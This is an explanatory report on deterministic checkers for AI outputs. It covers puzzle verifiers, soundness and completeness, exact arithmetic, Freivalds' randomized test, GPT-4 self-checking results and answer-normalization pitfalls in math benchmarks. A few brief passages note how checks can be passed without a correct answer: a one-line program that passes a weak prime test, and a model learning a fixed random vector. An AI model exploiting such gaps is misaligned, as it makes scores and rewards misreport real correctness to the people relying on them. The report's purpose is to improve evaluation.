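# Deterministic checking of AI model outputs: unit tests, arithmetic checks and their limits

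## What a deterministic check is

A deterministic check is a fixed program that marks an AI model's output as right or wrong. Researchers use these checks to score models on benchmarks, pick one answer out of many, and supply the reward during training. They work well for arithmetic, questions with one short answer, and much of programming, but are of little use for essays or advice.

The Game of 24 is about the simplest example. The player has to make 24 from four whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once. For the numbers 4, 4, 6 and 8, *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), a paper on searching through a language model's reasoning steps, gives the solution (6 − 4) × (4 + 8). A few lines of code can check that answer. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building applications on language models, publishes such a program in its documentation.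 It checks that the numbers in the proposed equation match the puzzle's four numbers and that the equation evaluates to 24. Both checks are needed, because a program that tested only the value would accept 12 + 12 for every puzzle.

A deterministic check is a function V(task, output) that returns either accept or reject, and always returns the same verdict for the same pair. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to write programs along with proofs that they work, uses the form v(x, y), with 1 and 0 as the verdicts. Software engineers have an older name for such a function, the test oracle, which goes back to work by William Howden in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a partial function from a record of a system's inputs and outputs to true or false, which means that some records get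 no value. A check for model outputs needs to return a verdict every time, even though models sometimes produce malformed answers, such as expressions with unbalanced brackets. The Game of 24 check in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) uses SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and reports an answer as malformed when SymPy throws an error.

The right verdict depends on the specification, the statement of what a correct output must satisfy. The rules of the Game of 24 are a specification in ordinary language, while Wilf and colleagues use formal ones. Their specification for a function that finds the largest element of a list assumes that the list is not empty, and requires that no element exceeds the returned value and that some element equals it. Without that last condition, a program that always returned the largest number the machine can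 hold would satisfy the specification. "Correct" therefore means that an output meets the specification, which may not capture what its writer wanted.

In this report, a goal test is a deterministic check of whether a proposed solution meets the task's own success conditions. The Game of 24 program is an example. The term comes from classical search, where an algorithm explores possible states until one of them passes. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) applies the term to language models that explore several lines of reasoning, and distinguishes it from evaluation, which estimates how promising an unfinished solution is. Sharon uses "goal test" more broadly, to include a language model's opinion of a finished story.

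### False accepts and false rejects

A check can go wrong in two directions.

| | Output meets the specification | Output does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| **Check accepts** | right verdict | false accept |
| **Check rejects** | false reject | right verdict |

Many papers call a false accept a "false positive" and a false reject a "false negative". A check is sound if it never accepts a wrong output, and complete if it never rejects a correct one. Wilf and colleagues express this with sets. If Y is the set of acceptable outputs for a task x, and Z is the set of outputs the check accepts, then the check is sound for x if Z ⊆ Y and complete if Y ⊆ Z.

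Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete, but neither is useful. A single false accept makes a check unsound, so the label applies equally to a check that errs once in a million outputs and one that errs half the time. For most checks that people run, error rates are more informative.

The Game of 24 program is both sound and complete, at least if its arithmetic is exact. Wilf and colleagues cite Rice's 1953 result that no general-purpose analysis of programs in a full programming language can be both. They choose soundness, so Verus, their verifier for Rust, rejects some correct programs until the writer adds hints for the proof.

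To count a check's errors, someone has to know the right answers. Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness against a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, and they concede that nobody knows it except in trivial cases. To count the false accepts of a real check, we need a second, better check, such as a larger set of tests or a careful human reader.

### Deterministic, objective and correct

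Sharon describes deterministic verification as "objective, reproducible validation", provided the output alone is enough to determine correctness. That condition is easily overlooked, and three different properties are easily confused. A check is deterministic if the same input always gives the same verdict. It is objective if no grader's opinion affects the marking. It is correct if the verdict matches the specification.

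Suppose an answer key mistakenly lists 56 as the answer to 7 × 9, and a program compares each answer with the key character by character. The program will reject 63 and accept 56 every time, on any machine, whoever runs it. The check is deterministic and objective but wrong about both answers. Running it again would not expose the mistake, because every run gives the same result.

The words "at marking time" also matter, because human judgment can enter earlier, when the labels are made. The AI company Anthropic's developer documentation recommends exact matching for tasks with clear-cut categories, such as a set of 1,000 tweets with sentiment labels from human readers. Comparing an output with a label is objective, but the label itself may not be. Someone had to decide whether a sarcastic tweet counted as positive, and the program applies that decision on every run.

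V is a function of the task and the output only if the tester holds fixed everything else that can affect the result. Barr and colleagues count platform settings and the contents of a database among the things that can change a system's behaviour, alongside the explicit input. A test with a time limit may pass on a fast machine and fail on a slow one. Sharon puts checks that depend on an outside environment in a separate class, and gives the example of Blocksworld, a toy planning problem in which a simulator carries out a plan for stacking blocks. But if the simulator always starts from the same state and follows fixed rules, its results are as repeatable as those of an arithmetic check. Sharon's distinction matters more for a live website, whose state can change between runs.

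### What the program compares the output with

A pass from one deterministic check can mean far more than a pass from another, depending on what each check compares the output with.

A goal test checks an output against the task's own conditions. An expression that uses the four numbers once each and equals 24 is a solution, so passing the test is proof. The expression is a certificate, an output that contains everything a program needs to confirm quickly that it solves the task. The test doesn't require a known solution, so it can run while the model is still working. For example, *interwhen* (2026), a framework for checking a model's reasoning as it goes along, stops the model once an expression passes. Formal verification is also a kind of goal test. When Verus accepts a program, the program meets its specification on every permitted input, provided the verifier's own software is sound.

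Other checks compare the output with a reference answer, which is a stored answer assumed to be right. Passing is still meant to prove the output correct, but the proof now depends on the reference answer being right and on the comparison recognizing that 0.5 and 1/2 are equal. The answer also has to be known in advance. Sharon's survey of published systems marks three that solve mathematics problems because their correctness check needs the reference answer, so the search could not have used that check to find a solution.

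A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result, for instance that sorting 3, 2, 2, 1 gives 1, 2, 2, 3. Benchmarks often grade with hidden tests, which the model does not see while it works. Running tests is much better than comparing a program's text with a stored solution, but the tests cover only the inputs that someone picked. Wilf and colleagues give the example of a task to write a function that determines whether a number is prime, where the only test uses the input 3. The one-line program `return n == 3` passes, although it is wrong about every other prime. A pass means only that the tests found no error in the program. Sharon puts unit tests in the same class as the Game of 24 arithmetic, which is fair in that both are deterministic, but misleading about how much a pass establishes.

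Some checks test only a necessary condition, such as format, length or type. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, train models to attach a confidence score to each answer. Part of the reward is 1 if the response has the expected tags and a score between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. This part isn't meant as evidence that the answer is right, and a response with perfect tags and an absurd answer earns it in full. Failing a check can be more informative than passing it. Barr and colleagues call the detection of obvious faults such as crashes an "implicit oracle", and a program that crashes on a valid input is faulty almost whatever its purpose. A missing tag is weaker evidence of a fault because the answer itself may be fine, so Luo and colleagues seem right to prompt the model again when they cannot extract an answer.

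Passing a set of unit tests is also only a necessary condition for correctness, assuming the tests themselves are right. Unit tests differ in that a good tester chooses inputs on which wrong programs are likely to fail, so a pass is some evidence that the program is correct. The strength of that evidence depends on the inputs.

### Human reviewers, reward models and judge models

Human review is the obvious alternative to a program. It is neither deterministic nor objective in the sense above, because two reviewers can disagree and one reviewer can change her mind, but it may still be more correct than any available program. Barr and colleagues treat the human as the last resort when nothing else is adequate. They allow that one could regard a human oracle as both sound and complete if correctness is just a human assessment. That view of correctness is plausible when judging whether a joke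 is funny, but much less so when checking whether a sum is right.

A learned reward model is a neural network trained to predict how good an output is. Sharon's survey classes such models as learned evaluators, whose values are "fitted to data rather than computed". Although the network normally returns nearly the same number for the same input, its score doesn't follow from any rule a person could apply by hand.

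A judge model, a language model that someone asks to grade another model's output, raises the same issue in a harder form. Luo and colleagues use one alongside three deterministic methods, and their paper gives a fair picture of current practice:

| Method | Benchmarks | When the answer counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts) | It is the same string as the reference answer |
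| Symbolic comparison | MATH-500, GSM8K, Big-Math (mathematics) | The program Math-Verify finds it equivalent to the reference answer |
| Code execution | MBPP (short Python problems) | The program passes every supplied test |
| Judge model | TriviaQA, SimpleQA, CommonsenseQA, GPQA (general and scientific questions) | The judge outputs "YES" |

The paper's formula for the standard correctness reward is 1 if y = ŷ and 0 otherwise, where y is the true answer and ŷ is the model's. Depending on the dataset, y = ŷ can mean that the two answers are identical text, that they are mathematically equivalent, that the model's answer passes some tests, or that another model approves it.

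The judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. It receives the question, the reference answer and the answer it is grading. A check that uses a reference answer is therefore not necessarily deterministic. Anthropic's *Empirical performance evaluations* likewise says that a "golden answer" can be a mandatory exact match or a point of comparison for a human or a model. Luo and colleagues run the judge at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). They call its output "(almost) deterministic" when the hardware and software are fixed.

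If the judge were fully repeatable, it would be a fixed program and would meet the bare definition of V. It should still be excluded, because nobody wrote down a rule for its verdicts. Anyone can work out an exact-match verdict from the two strings, but the only way to find out the judge's verdict is to run it. That verdict depends on whatever the model picked up in training, so the judge fails the test of objectivity because learned opinion enters at marking time.

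Luo and colleagues also had two other judges, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, mark the same outputs, both without random sampling. Their main measure is roughly the average error rate as a model goes from answering only the questions it is most confident about to answering all of them, so lower is better. The three judges gave 0.51, 0.59 and 0.61 for a model with ordinary correctness training, and 0.46, 0.56 and 0.59 for one trained with Luo and colleagues' own method. Their method did better under every judge, which is what they wanted to show. But changing the judge moved the score by up to 0.10 for the first model and 0.13 for the second, while changing the training method moved it by at most 0.05. The judges must have disagreed about some answers, and at least one judge was wrong about each of those, however repeatable its marking was.

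Some of this was avoidable, because CommonsenseQA and GPQA are multiple-choice benchmarks, where a program could compare letters. For MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, the paper describes both a judge model and matching by letter. For training, the researchers relied on deterministic checks and chose data that suited them. They kept 15,000 of the more than 250,000 mathematics problems in BigMath, all of suitable difficulty and with numerical answers, so that a program could mark them reliably. They list open-ended writing and multi-turn conversation as outside the method's scope, because the method needs correctness that a program can verify.

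## Checking arithmetic puzzles and calculations

A full check for the Game of 24 takes five steps. For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, give the solution (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The program handles it like this:

1. It parses the text into an expression, and rejects malformed text.
2. It rejects the expression if it contains anything except whole numbers, brackets and the four operations.
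3. It lists the numbers in the expression, here 10, 4, 13 and 9, and confirms that they are the puzzle's numbers, each appearing exactly as often as in the puzzle.
4. It evaluates the expression: 10 − 4 = 6, 13 − 9 = 4, and 6 × 4 = 24. It rejects any expression that divides by zero.
5. It compares the result with 24.

Leaving out a step lets wrong answers through. Without step 3, 12 + 12 passes. Without step 2, 4! × 1 × 1 × 1 passes for the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 4, because 4! (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) is 24, although that puzzle has no legal solution. Step 4 is needed because models often write out a whole equation, and the total they state may be false. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model that had to make 406 answered 261 + 278 − 229 + 194 = 406, but the left side is 504. The program has to work out the left side itself and ignore the stated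 total.

Step 3 has to check how often each number appears as well as which numbers appear. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, by Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati, describes its Game of 24 check in the main text as simplifying the expression and comparing it with 24. Read literally, that description would allow 12 + 12, but the logs in the appendix show that the program was stricter. For the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 6 ÷ (1 ÷ 4), which equals 24 but leaves out one of the 1s. The program rejected it, with feedback that the expression had to consist of exactly 1, 1, 4 and 6.

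The same log contains an arguable false reject. One turn earlier, GPT-4 had written a correct solution, (6 ÷ (1 ÷ 4)) × 1, but had put a sentence about division by zero before it. The program treated the whole response as the expression and rejected it as malformed. GPT-4 then dropped the × 1 and got the puzzle wrong. The prompt required the answer to come first, so whether the rejection was an error depends on whether the specification includes the format or only the rules of the puzzle.

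### Exact fractions and rounding

The numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 can make 24 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), but a checking program can reject this correct answer because of rounding. With exact fractions, 8 ÷ 3 is 8/3, subtracting it from 3 leaves 1/3, and 8 divided by 1/3 is 24. Most programming languages by default do such divisions in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only about 16 significant digits. In Python, 8/3 becomes 2.6666666666666665, the subtraction gives 0.3333333333333335, and the final result is 23.99999999999999, which fails a test for exact equality with 24.

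The cleanest fix is to calculate with exact fractions, as SymPy does when it parses the expression itself. (Checking whether two algebraic formulas are equal is harder.) The other common fix is to accept any result within a small tolerance of 24, such as 0.000001. This is safe in the Game of 24 because, with whole numbers up to 13, every result is a fraction whose denominator is at most 13³ = 2,197, so any result other than 24 misses it by at least 1/2,197, or about 0.0005. A tolerance of 0.1 would be too loose because it would accept 2 × 12 + 1 ÷ 13, which is about 24.08.

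Larger numbers make near misses much closer. Suppose the numbers are 1, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 and the target is 10. The expression 10 + 1 ÷ (25 × 50 × 75 × 100) uses each number once and exceeds 10 by about 0.0000001, so a checker with a tolerance of 0.000001 would wrongly accept it. Exact fractions require almost no computation for expressions of this size, so there is little reason to use a tolerance instead.

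### Countdown, Sudoku, graph colouring and plans

Those six numbers could come from Countdown, a British television game that began in 1982. *The (Final) Countdown* (Alliot, 2015) describes its numbers round, in which players receive six numbers from a set that contains 1 to 10 twice, plus 25, 50, 75 and 100. They combine these with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. Researchers use Countdown as a harder version of the Game of 24 because both the number of inputs and the target can vary.

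Papers on Countdown don't all use the same rules. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) requires the player to use every number exactly once, while *LLM-First Search* (2025) allows each number at most once. With the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the target 10, the answer 1 + 4 + 5 is wrong under the first rule but correct under the second. Accuracies from two Countdown papers may therefore not be comparable, even if both checks work perfectly.

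Some versions require a chain of equations instead of one expression. *Breaking Diffusion* (2026) gives the example of making 14 from 97, 38, 3 and 17: 97 − 38 = 59, 59 − 17 = 42, 42 ÷ 3 = 14. It counts a chain as correct if every equation is true, every operand is an input number or an earlier result, and the last result is the target. As worded, these conditions don't limit how often a number can be used, so 17 ÷ 17 = 1, 17 − 3 = 14, 14 × 1 = 14 would satisfy them. The program may well be stricter than this description, as it was for Stechly and colleagues, so the code is a more reliable guide to what such a check accepts.

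The other standard puzzles also have checks with several conditions, and each condition is there for a reason.

| Puzzle | What the program confirms | A false accept if one condition is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Each row, column and block contains 1 to 9 once, and the printed digits are unchanged | The same finished grid, for every puzzle |
| Graph colouring | Every vertex has a colour, neighbours have different colours, and there are no more colours than allowed | A separate colour for each vertex |
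| Planning | Each action is possible when its turn comes, and the last state meets the goal | A plan that reaches the goal by an impossible move |

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, connecting some of them. Stechly and colleagues print an example with 14 vertices, 17 edges and three permitted colours, along with a proposed colouring. Their program loops through the edges and compares the colours at the two ends. It finds two mistakes. Neighbouring vertices 1 and 13 both have colour 1, and neighbouring vertices 9 and 11 both have colour 3. The main text again describes only part of the check, the loop over the edges. The researchers labelled colourings with too many colours as wrong, so they must also have checked the number of colours somewhere.

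VAL is an established program for checking plans. A planning problem specifies a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions, each with preconditions and effects. VAL goes through the plan in order, confirms that each action's preconditions hold, updates the state, and finally tests the goal. River-crossing puzzles show why the intermediate states matter. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) represents each state of such a puzzle as a list of 0s and 1s that records which bank the farmer and each item are on, so a solution is a path of permitted moves from the first state to the last. In the traditional version with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, a plan that starts by taking the cabbage across leaves the wolf alone with the goat. The plan fails at that move, even if everyone would be on the far bank at the end.

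### What a certificate doesn't prove

Each of these solutions is a certificate, and complexity theory uses certificates to define a class of problems called NP. A decision problem asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a graph can be coloured with three colours. It belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one.

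Graph colouring is NP-complete, and so is Sudoku on grids of arbitrary size. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Katz and colleagues that the general Countdown problem is also NP-complete. The paper counts 30,965,760 possible constructions for six numbers, before removing duplicates and invalid calculations. This is the product of 6! = 720 orders, 42 ways to place the brackets and 4⁵ = 1,024 choices of operations. Checking one construction takes five operations and a comparison.

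NP concerns how difficulty grows with problem size, so it is of little use for describing a puzzle of fixed size. The same count for the Game of 24 gives 4! × 5 × 4³ = 7,680 constructions, and a computer can try them all in a fraction of a second. Planning doesn't quite fit NP either, because even the shortest solutions to some planning problems are exponentially long. The time VAL needs depends on the length of the plan, which may be much larger than the problem.

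A certificate can prove that a puzzle has a solution, but not that it has none. If a model outputs the claim that 1, 1, 1 and 4 can't make 24, the five-step check has no expression to evaluate. A program can confirm the claim by trying all 7,680 constructions, but that amounts to solving the puzzle. Nobody knows a general form of short certificate for proving that a large NP-complete problem has no solution, and most complexity theorists expect that there isn't one.

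Calling a six-step plan the shortest makes a claim of the same sort, that no plan with five or fewer steps works. VAL can confirm that the six-step plan is valid, which proves that six steps are enough, but this check doesn't rule out a shorter plan. Similarly, the claim that a puzzle has only one solution means that no second solution exists. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) uses one program to check moves against the rules and a separate solver to confirm that each of its logic puzzles has exactly one solution.

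Some negative claims have short proofs that are easy to check. In Stechly and colleagues' graph, vertices 0, 9 and 11 are all neighbours of one another, so two colours can't be enough. Optimality is also easy to check when the optimum is easy to compute. For example, a program can use a standard algorithm to calculate the length of the shortest route through a graph and compare it with the length of the proposed route.

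### Calculations without a certificate

If a model answers 221 to "What is 13 × 17?", nothing in the answer helps to confirm it, so the obvious check is to redo the multiplication. For ordinary arithmetic this takes little compute, and with exact integers it accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. It works because computers are reliable at arithmetic, whereas in the puzzles the checker can be much weaker than the solver. The answer to the reverse question, "Which two primes multiply to 221?", does serve as a certificate, since anyone can check it by multiplying 13 by 17.

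Before computers, recalculating took a lot of work, so bookkeepers checked answers with a shortcut called casting out nines. They added up the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit was left. To check that 13 × 17 = 221, they would reduce 13 to 4 and 17 to 8. The product of 4 and 8 is 32, which reduces to 5. The digits of 221 also add up to 5, so the answer passes. An answer of 222 would fail because it reduces to 6.

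The method works because 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder. A correct product therefore always passes, but so does any answer that is wrong by a multiple of 9, including 212, whose digits also add up to 5. In the terms used earlier, casting out nines is complete but not sound. If errors were random, it would miss about one in nine, but people often swap two digits, which never changes the sum. A similar test with elevens, which alternately adds and subtracts the digits, catches this swap because 221 and 212 leave remainders of 1 and 3.

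A random test is a much stronger shortcut for checking large calculations. Suppose A, B and C are tables of numbers (matrices) with n rows and n columns, and a model claims that AB = C. Multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed choosing a random column r of 0s and 1s, calculating A(Br) and Cr, and accepting the claim if the two are equal. This takes about 3n² multiplications, which for n = 1,000 is three million instead of a billion.

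If AB = C, the test always passes. If not, it passes with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D = AB − C, and suppose the entry d in row i and column j of D isn't zero. The test can pass only if Dr is zero in every row. If all the other entries of r are held fixed, changing entry j from 0 to 1 changes row i of Dr by d, so at most one of the two choices makes that row zero. Each choice is equally likely, which gives the bound of 1/2. With k independent columns, the chance of a false accept is at most 1/2ᵏ, so 20 columns bring it below one in a million.

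For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the model's answer, C, has 51 instead of 50. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the test rejects C. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the wrong answer passes.

Freivalds' test isn't deterministic, since two runs on the same output can give different results. A tester could make it deterministic by fixing the random numbers in advance, but a program that always used r = (1, 0) would accept that wrong 51 on every run. The error bound holds only if the choice of r doesn't depend on the output, and a model that could learn the fixed values of r could pass the test without getting the product right.

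### GPT-4 and an external checker

The Game of 24 became a standard test because language models did poorly on it at first. Yao and colleagues took 1,362 games from a website that ranks them by how long people take to solve them, and tested GPT-4 on the relatively hard games ranked 901 to 1,000. GPT-4 succeeded 7.3% of the time when asked for an answer directly, and 4.0% when asked to write out intermediate steps. About 60% of the attempts with intermediate steps had already gone wrong after the first step.

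The Tree of Thoughts method splits the Game of 24 into three equations. GPT-4 proposes several possible first equations, then rates whether the remaining numbers can make 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The search keeps the five most promising candidates and repeats the process. This raised the success rate to 74%, or 45% when the search kept only one candidate. A fixed check marked the final equations, but the model's own ratings guided the search.

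Stechly and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could judge solutions better than it could produce them, an idea people often support by analogy to NP. They gave GPT-4 100 problems each from the Game of 24, graph colouring and two planning domains, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle as Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions. In one setup, GPT-4 proposed a solution, criticized it in a separate query, and tried again with the criticism in its prompt until it approved an answer or ran out of time. In another, a sound external checker provided the criticism instead, for up to 15 rounds. In a third, GPT-4 received the original question repeatedly with no feedback, and the checker picked out a correct answer if there was one.

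| Task | One answer | GPT-4 as its own checker | External checker, "wrong" as the only feedback | External checker, 15 fresh attempts | External checker, 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 14% |

Self-checking made the results worse on every task except Blocksworld, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld, and often replaced good answers with bad ones. In the Game of 24, its judgments were 87% accurate. It accepted 10.4% of wrong expressions and rejected 20.7% of right ones. But if only 5% of its answers are right, then out of 1,000 answers it would accept about 40 of the 50 right ones and about 99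 of the 950 wrong ones, so most of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

The table's results for the external checker show that GPT-4 sometimes produces a right answer and that a sound checker can recognize it. They don't show GPT-4 becoming better at the puzzles, because a single answer gets one chance and the fresh attempts get 15 or 25. Detailed feedback usually added little. Telling GPT-4 the value of its expression raised its Game of 24 score only from 36% to 38%, although naming the first error raised its Blocksworld score from 60% to 87%. The researchers also gave GPT-4 150 direct attempts at the Game of 24, at roughly the cost of a Tree of Thoughts run, and reached 70%. Repeated guessing and checking could therefore match much of what had looked like skilful search.

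When the prompt asked GPT-4 to reason before giving its verdict, its accuracy at checking Game of 24 answers rose to 98.8%, and it then solved 32% of the games with self-checking. The experiment therefore doesn't show that language models can't check arithmetic. But the reasoning took 17 times as many output tokens, and a few lines of code can do the same check perfectly. With the same change to the prompt, GPT-4 still solved 0% of the graph colouring problems with self-checking.

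Later work on Tree of Thoughts is consistent with this. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, varied the model that proposes steps separately from the model that judges them. Larger models were much better at proposing, but in the Game of 24 the choice of judge made almost no difference. Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026), in *Framework of Thoughts*, ran the method with GPT-4o on the same 100 games and solved 63%, or 66% after tuning. GPT-4o was already an old model by then, so these results are better evidence about the method than about what current models can do.

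### Puzzle generators and recent results

Solutions to a fixed list of 1,362 games may end up in a model's training data, so many researchers now use programs that make new puzzles on demand. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides a library of more than 100 such programs, each with its own checker. Each program takes difficulty settings and a random seed, a number that makes the result repeatable, and its checker tests an answer against the puzzle. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses tasks from this library, including Countdown, small Sudokus, the Tower of Hanoi and shortest paths. Researchers also use the checkers' results as rewards in training.

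A generator of small puzzles soon repeats itself. Four whole numbers from 1 to 13 make only 1,820 different Game of 24 problems, so Stojanovski and colleagues' claim that no two generated puzzles are identical can't hold for puzzles this small. A better safeguard against testing a model on puzzles it has already seen is to make the test puzzles harder than the training ones. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) does this with Reasoning Gym's Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. The test puzzles give each person one more characteristic than any puzzle in training. For Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, the generator keeps a puzzle only if its own solver finds a solution within a set search depth. This guarantees that a solution exists, so the checker doesn't need to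 handle claims that there is none.

In 2025 tests on Reasoning Gym's harder settings, models trained specifically for reasoning clearly outperformed the rest. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5% and DeepSeek-R1 59.5%, while the best general-purpose model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 41.5%. Scores depended heavily on difficulty, so a single figure for "puzzle ability" means little unless the difficulty is also given. Moving from the easy to the hard versions lowered o3-mini's score by 33.8% on graph problems and 71.9% on code.

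Models still write false arithmetic when they can't reach the target. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compares small models trained on Countdown, and in one comparison the best of them wrote a true final equation only 54.8% of the time. The models probably follow a path with no solution and then write the target at the end anyway.

Waugh's benchmark uses puzzles made by people instead of a generator. He collected 62,231 logic puzzles of 94 varieties from a Japanese puzzle community, where posting solutions is considered rude, and chose 300 of them, covering 20 varieties, for testing. The checker can examine every intermediate position, and its messages show which rule was broken and where, such as "Duplicate number in row". It tests simple local rules first and conditions on the whole board last, so an unfinished board doesn't automatically count as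 a mistake.

He tested 51 models in early 2026. When they had to give the whole solution at once, the best scores were 27.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking and 27.0% for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort. When GPT-5.2 could make moves and consult the checker as it went, its score rose from 20.2% to 56.0% on the same puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking rose from almost zero to 30.0%. In the earlier GPT-4 results, detailed feedback usually helped little. The difference may be because newer models make better use of feedback or because these puzzles let them correct one move at a time. Timeouts and other technical failures affected more than a quarter of GPT-5.2's attempts with the checker, so its score doesn't reflect skill alone.

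Newer models have since replaced all of these and would probably score higher. At the time, though, the models were far behind the conventional solver that Waugh used to confirm the answers, which had solved every puzzle in the collection. The best model solved all of the norinori puzzles, which involve shading pairs of cells, but only 33.3% of the Sudokus.

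## Comparing a final answer with a stored one

A program can check a puzzle solution using only the puzzle's rules, but most mathematics questions ask for a value, so the program needs a reference answer. Benchmarks of this kind include GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and sets of questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The model writes a solution in ordinary text, and the program has to find the final answer, convert it to a standard form, and check whether it equals the reference answer.

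Many false rejects happen because the checker fails to find the answer in the model's output. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used to run a public ranking that tested models on the 1,324 hardest problems in MATH, among other tasks. As Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains, the ranking's program searched for the words "Final answer is", followed by the answer and "I hope it is correct". A correct answer got no credit if the model wrote "So it's 1/9" instead or put the answer in a box, as many models do.

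Looser rules cause different errors. A simple one takes the last number in the response. Given "She has 18 eggs left of the original 24", the program extracts 24 and rejects a correct answer. Math-Verify, Hugging Face's replacement, works through a ranked list of text patterns. According to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, it starts with the most specific answer formats, tries later matches before earlier ones, and normally keeps the first match it can convert into a SymPy expression.

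FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred very difficult problems from the research organization Epoch AI, avoids this search. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) requires the model to submit a Python function that takes no inputs and returns an object of a stated type, often a whole number or a SymPy expression. The scoring program runs the function for up to 30 seconds and compares the result with the reference answer.

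### One half in four notations

Suppose a question asks for a probability and the reference answer is 1/2. Four models answer 1/2, 0.5, `\frac{1}{2}` and 50%. The third is the code for a fraction in LaTeX, the typesetting system most mathematicians use. All four are correct.

| What the program compares | 1/2 | 0.5 | `\frac{1}{2}` | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text as written | accept | reject | reject | reject |
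| The text, after rewriting LaTeX fractions with a slash | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| Numerical values, within a tolerance | accept | accept | accept | depends on the rule for % |
| SymPy expressions, using SymPy's equality operator | accept | reject | accept | depends on the rule for % |

The comparison in the last row rejects 0.5 because, since version 1.13, SymPy's equality operator has treated this decimal as an approximation, and so as different from the exact fraction. A program that compares formulas therefore also needs a numerical comparison.

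No rule for percent signs suits every question. The comparison code that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released with MATH deletes them, so 50% becomes 50. This works if the question asks for a percentage and the reference answer is 50, but not if the reference answer is 1/2. Math-Verify instead reads 100% as 1. The MATH code also rewrites 0.5 as `\frac{1}{2}` but has no such rule for 0.25, so a model that answers in decimals can be marked correct when the answer is a half but wrong when it is a quarter.

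Normalizing an answer can also cause false accepts. If a program deletes commas to read 1,234 as a number, it will turn the list "1,2" into 12 and accept it when the reference answer is 12.

Most checkers try several comparisons in turn and accept the answer as soon as one succeeds. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a project to train reasoning models, describes a program that does this with Math-Verify. It first compares the two answers as text after parsing, and runs the full mathematical comparison only if the texts differ. Adding another comparison can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it reduces false rejections but may add false acceptances. The developers also found that parsing a bare reference answer could change it and make a correct answer wrong, which they prevented by putting the answer in a box first.

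These details can change scores a lot. When Hugging Face re-graded all 3,751 models on its ranking with Math-Verify, the average model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points, although the models themselves had not changed. On the algebra and prealgebra problems, some models gained nearly 90 points. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled because those models usually put their answers in boxes.

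### Richardson's theorem

To compare two formulas, a program can subtract one from the other and try to simplify the difference to zero. SymPy can do this for sin²x + cos²x and 1, for example. But in 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no program can do it for all formulas.

His theorem concerns expressions in one real variable x. They can contain x, the rational numbers, π and the natural logarithm of 2, combined by addition, subtraction and multiplication. They can also contain the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions, with one expression placed inside another. No program can correctly decide, for every such expression, whether it equals zero for all x.

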